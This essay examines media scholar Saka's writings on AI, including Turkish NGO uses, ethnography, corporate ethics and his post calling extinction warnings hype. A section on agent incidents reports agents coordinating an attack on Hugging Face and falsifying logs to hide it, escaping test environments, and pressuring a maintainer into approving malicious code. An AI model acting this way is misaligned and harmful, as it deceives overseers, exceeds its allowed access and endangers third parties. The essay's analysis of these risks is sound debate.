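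Some organisations were already using AI for practical work. After the earthquakes of 6 February 2023 destroyed many roads, the organisation İhtiyaç Haritası built a WhatsApp chatbot that planned routes for small vehicles carrying supplies from its depot. Çağrı Önar, who works on technology for civil society groups, said big companies' usage limits had hindered emergency work like this.

A single meeting is weak evidence about Turkish civil society, and this one was part of Saka's Google-funded AI literacy project. A Google.org representative gave the opening speech, which may have discouraged criticism of big technology companies. Saka notes that several major worries about AI, including job losses and privacy, did not come up, given who was there and what the meeting was about.

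Even so, the report is in some tension with his later keynotes. Önar suggested putting the libraries of Turkish NGOs into AI systems so that others could benefit, which is nearly the opposite of what Te Hiku did. The NGOs wanted AI to work better in Turkish, and most were willing to cooperate with large companies to achieve this. In his 2026 talks Saka speaks for people whom AI leaves out, but he doesn't mention that many of the people he had listened to were asking for more AI.

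### Universities and the case for ethnography

Saka makes the case for his own field in "There Is No Neutral Machine", the keynote he gave at Bilgi on 9 May 2026. He argues that algorithms now help decide who gets welfare, a job or a loan, so citizens of a democracy need to be able to understand and challenge them. Companies keep the systems secret, and the neural networks are hard to interpret anyway, but researchers can still study the workplaces where algorithms are made and the people who live with their decisions.

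Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare systems in the United States is his best example. She spent time in welfare offices and homeless shelters and found that the software had sped up discrimination against the poor instead of removing it. Taina Bucher's work on Facebook is another good example. Users changed when and what they posted because of their own theories about the newsfeed, which she could not have learned from the code alone.

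Several of his other examples prove less than he claims. He says a technical audit would have found nothing wrong with an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. But Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by auditing the algorithm, comparing its scores with measures of patients' health. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, both computer scientists, exposed the failures of commercial facial recognition by measuring error rates separately for darker-skinned women. Amazon's own engineers found that its hiring tool marked women down. In these cases people with technical skills asked a social question, which supports Saka's call for engineers and social scientists to work together, but not his suggestion that technical evaluation can't detect such problems.

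Following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, Saka also warns that people who hand over memory, judgement and interpretation to machines may lose these abilities themselves, although the same tools can also help them think. He doesn't conclude that academics should avoid AI, and in spring 2026 he wrote that he relies on both Claude and Perplexity. He described a talk at Özyeğin University as "livelier and anecdotal", and had Claude turn it into "an essay with proper citations". He doesn't explain how a scholar or student can tell when this kind of help starts to weaken their own abilities.

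Saka argues that generative AI can't acquire what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, the skills people have but can't fully put into words, such as a teacher's reading of a classroom. He considers this a limit "by design" that better models won't remove. This is too strong, because language models learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules. That is how they picked up grammar that most native speakers can't explain. A better version of the argument is that much tacit knowledge leaves no record for a model to learn from.

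In the summer of 2026, Saka wrote in "The Knowledge Not Yet Written", a post in his series on academia, that generative systems are "extraordinarily good" at summarising and organising the written record. He considers ethnography "more important than ever" because ethnographers bring back knowledge that isn't in that record.

If he meant that AI can only rework what people have already written, he was wrong, because in 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs that nobody had found before. But a proof follows from what is already known, so a model can find it without observing anything new. A model can't work out from published texts what TÜBİTAK's developers privately think a Turkish model is for. Somebody has to get access to the developers and persuade them to talk, and Saka's trouble with access shows how slow that can be.

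AI may take over some of this work too. Chatbots can already conduct interviews, and the handbook that includes Saka's chapter also has one by Kevin Walker called "AI as participant observer" and one by Gabriele Carmelo Rosato on AI-assisted ethnography. An AI interviewer could question far more developers than Saka will ever meet, but it would be less likely to notice details like the leopard on the hoodie.

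## What does Saka make of AI companies' talk of ethics and extinction?

Saka distrusted AI companies' statements about ethics well before he wrote about extinction risk. In *Hypocrisy of Ethical claims. Claude's recent Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy updates* (2025), he called a change in how Anthropic uses people's conversations with Claude "another example of abusing ethics". He wrote that Claude "remains one of my favorite AI assistants" but that he had never taken the company's ethical stance seriously, so the change did not disappoint him much.

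Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they had switched this on. Under the new terms it does so unless they switch it off, as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice about whether their data helps improve its models, but they already had that choice. Many people never change such settings, so Saka had good reason to complain.

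The rest of his post is an AI-compiled digest and less reliable. Its claims that the new terms shift liability onto users and allow more surveillance both rest on a single Reddit thread. The thread's URL includes the words "explained by Claude", so the digest apparently relied on a chatbot's interpretation of its own maker's terms.

Saka was angrier in *Palantir's manifesto at X* (2026), where he called the company's manifesto a "fascist declaration". Palantir had posted 22 political points, according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). The company described some cultures as "harmful" and "middling" and wrote that Silicon Valley owes the United States "a moral debt", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*. Other critics soon made similar charges, using the word "techno-fascism".

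His political argument is more interesting. If big technology companies openly act for one state, he wrote, other states are justified in regulating them, and nobody can call a state authoritarian "just because it restricts or bans software". This is reasonable within limits. A government may have good grounds to keep Palantir out of its ministries but none for blocking a social network, and Saka himself said on television in 2024 that such blocks mostly hurt ordinary users. He also says that Palantir is more extreme than the rest of Silicon Valley, which makes it weak evidence about other companies.

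He then asked Perplexity for "initial reactions" to the manifesto. The answer describes a very short post about software and war, which doesn't sound like the 22 points. Five of its footnotes link to pages with dates in their web addresses, all earlier than the manifesto, so those pages can't contain reactions to it.

According to the same answer, Anthropic had refused to support mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. But a video summary that Saka posted earlier in 2026 describes the Pentagon using Claude in military operations. Anthropic's ethics clearly have limits, but the company took its rules seriously enough to lose government business over them. Saka made his dismissive remark about Anthropic in 2025, before this dispute, and does not revisit the remark in his comments on Palantir.

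### The post of 10 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity this decade.

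Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Saka's opening paragraph leaves out that Hubinger considered current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

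Saka published *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (2026) two days after the resignation. "I am so fed up with doomy statements from the AI leaders," he began, adding that he may have lost his patience. He summarised the news, then introduced "an in-depth report curated by Perplexity".

The headline, the two exasperated sentences and the line introducing Perplexity can safely be attributed to Saka. His news summary contains a footnote number, so Perplexity may have drafted part of that too. The text below the summary is written in the first person "as a media scholar", but as with his 2025 recap, that doesn't show that Saka wrote it. He published it all under a headline that makes the same argument, so it is fair to treat the argument as one he endorses, but not to quote the wording as his.

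The Perplexity text grants that people like Coxon and Hubinger are probably sincere, but focuses on who gets to make such warnings and how the warnings affect markets, regulators and the public. Its main charges are that the warnings make the companies' products look powerful, help the companies shape regulation and draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Saka's tags for the post, which appear on his page *Future of work*, include "Global South" and "sovereign AI", so he evidently connects the subject with his own work on who controls AI.

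### The timeline

Most of the evidence is in a timeline that starts in May 2023. That month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying the world should treat extinction risk from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who were not running AI companies, also signed, which makes the statement harder to explain as corporate marketing. Yann LeCun of Meta, however, said that most researchers reacted to such prophecies by "face palming", and more than 1,300 people signed a counter-letter organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing.

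The best evidence of hypocrisy concerns OpenAI. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models. Days later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, but he took this back within 48 hours. *TIME* later obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 out of the law's "high risk" category. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to choose its own regulation, but it shows little about Anthropic and nothing about Coxon.

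Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, fits the charge of marketing best. In November 2025 he called superintelligence an "anti-goal" that would be very hard to contain, while announcing that his own team was building a "humanist" version. The charge is a poor fit for the May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The Perplexity text counts this warning as part of the doom, but unemployment is the kind of ordinary harm that talk of extinction supposedly crowds out.

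The entry on political money also offers evidence on both sides. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its opponent, Leading the Future, is a $125 million network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic may well want rules that suit it. But if warnings about extinction simply served the industry, it would be odd for other parts of it to spend three times as much fighting the regulation they encourage.

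The timeline ends in the week Coxon resigned. That week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most powerful product yet. The contrast is damning, though competition partly explains it. Coxon told Axios that companies "under pressure to race" have to cut corners, so people inside them can be frightened of a technology and still hurry to build it. They can also be right about the danger even if they are hypocrites, just as Saka's criticism isn't wrong because he uses Claude while accusing its maker of abusing ethics.

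Coxon is an awkward example for a post about "AI leaders". He was not an executive, and he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He also wrote that executives tone down their fears in public "to sound sensible" and express them in private. The Perplexity text quotes this as a sign of sincerity, but it is also evidence against the headline, because people who hype something normally exaggerate in public. However, readers have only Coxon's word for what executives say privately.

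### Hype, criti-hype and ghost stories

The Perplexity text takes its theory from three earlier criticisms. The first is from *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who see people who promote AI and people who fear it as two sides of the same coin. In the text's paraphrase, saying "it's going to kill us all" is another way of calling AI very powerful.

The book's own wording is somewhat different. According to the passage that Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, both sides believe that AI's development is inevitable and that it will be autonomous, powerful and "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". This describes Amodei well, since he has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and of a very good one at 75%. But it doesn't fit people who want governments to stop the development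 of superintelligence, because they clearly don't think it is inevitable.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but describes the effects as bad instead of good. He was mainly writing about critics outside the industry. Others now use the word for companies that criticise themselves, as Jones (2026) does in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. In both uses, a warning is criti-hype only if the claims behind it are inflated, and the two sides disagree about whether they are. Saka's own warnings about AI grooming could also be called criti-hype, since they assume that chatbots will greatly influence what people believe.

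Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called stories about existential risk "effectively advertisements" for a technology that only a handful of companies have. Many writers agreed with her in autumn 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) make roughly this case. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) names data centres and AI weapons as the overlooked harms.

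Somebody could test the claim about distraction, for example by counting stories about data centres before and after Coxon resigned. The timeline contains no such figures.

Blix and Glimmer, who share the politics of this approach, also criticize it. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, they say that calling AI hype, or calling doomerism advertising, is "dangerously inadequate" when AI tools are already getting people's visas revoked and a jobs crisis is unfolding. This is a problem for Saka's post, because claims about AI's power become harder to dismiss as salesmanship the more harm AI does now.

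### The agent incidents

One entry in the timeline concerns the behaviour of AI agents themselves. According to the Perplexity text, in summer 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and many tried to hide what they had done, some by building tools to falsify their activity logs. Agents considered telling a human in only six of 1,300 transcripts, and none did. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real companies' systems from test environments, and Meta disclosed one. The UK's AI Security Institute also found an agent that had invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious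 code.

The Perplexity text calls this the strongest evidence "the doomers" have. But it says the incidents concern containment, the integrity of tests and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended. It therefore classes them as problems of governance and engineering "rather than machine malevolence".

That contrast misrepresents the argument for extinction risk, which does not depend on malevolence. Suppose a company trains a very capable system to pursue some goal and gets the goal slightly wrong. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually achieve it better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It may then deceive people or resist correction because they are in its way, without hating them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is an AI that makes paperclips and ends up using the whole world as raw material. An agent that falsifies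 its logs to finish a task is a small, real case of the same pattern.

Coxon and Hubinger would probably accept the words "governance" and "engineering". Coxon complains that companies are racing, which is a failure of governance, and Hubinger that nobody has worked out how to align a superintelligence, which is largely an engineering problem. They disagree with Saka about what happens if nobody solves these problems in time. Coxon did encourage the science-fiction picture, though, when he said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*.

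The incidents show that current agents sometimes pursue aims their developers didn't intend and hide what they are doing, but they don't establish Hubinger's number. Predicting extinction also requires assuming that much more capable systems will behave the same way, that they could overpower everyone, and that developers won't find a fix first. Each assumption is open to dispute, and the post would have been stronger if it had disputed them.

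### Can a self-serving warning be true?

The post concentrates on the effects of warnings, but describing those effects can't show that the warnings are false. A company that sells flood insurance profits from talk of floods, but we would have to study the river to find out whether a town will flood.

The company's interest is a reason not to take its word for it, so the post does weaken Amodei's 25% as testimony. But it gives no reason to think that the true figure is 1%, or zero. The headline needs such a reason, because "hype" means exaggeration. The complaint about crowding out needs one too. Extinction deserves a great deal of attention if the chance of it within a decade is anywhere near 10%, and almost none if the chance is practically zero, so Saka can't judge whether it gets too much without asking whether the warnings are true.

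Scott Alexander and David Karpf both discuss this kind of argument, though neither was answering Saka. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was addressing "cynical commentators" in general, and Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, posted a few hours before Saka did.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) relies mainly on experts who don't work for the companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That outcome is broader than Hubinger's "kill all humans", and skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Academics in the field may also gain from its importance. Still, most of them have no AI product to sell,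 so the survey is useful evidence that researchers can have this worry without being paid by Anthropic.

Alexander also points out that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. This is nearly decisive evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to sell Claude. It weakens Saka's argument much less, because Saka already grants that the warnings are sincere, and a sincere belief can later become good for business.

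Karpf's view in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) is closer to Saka's. He thinks the insiders mean what they say and that marketing hype is a by-product of their warnings, but he argues that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". In his view, almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, which he compares to Scientology. He thinks its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions.

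Karpf's position is more coherent than the headline on Saka's post, since it doesn't assume that anyone is selling something. But it also only explains why people hold a belief, and doesn't show that the belief is wrong. It explains Hubinger better than Hinton, who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, as Ball (2026) recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. It is also hard to believe that half of the 1,580 conference authors are Rationalists.

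Karpf adds that these insiders want the industry to regulate itself, or at most to write agreements that governments then enforce. Anthropic's $40 million for pro-regulation campaigning suggests otherwise, unless the company expects to write the rules. Karpf also has little hope that the Trump administration will regulate AI well, so he would slow the industry by opposing new data centres. He writes that people can use the insiders' warnings as one more argument against the centres, as long as they don't rely on the insiders as allies.
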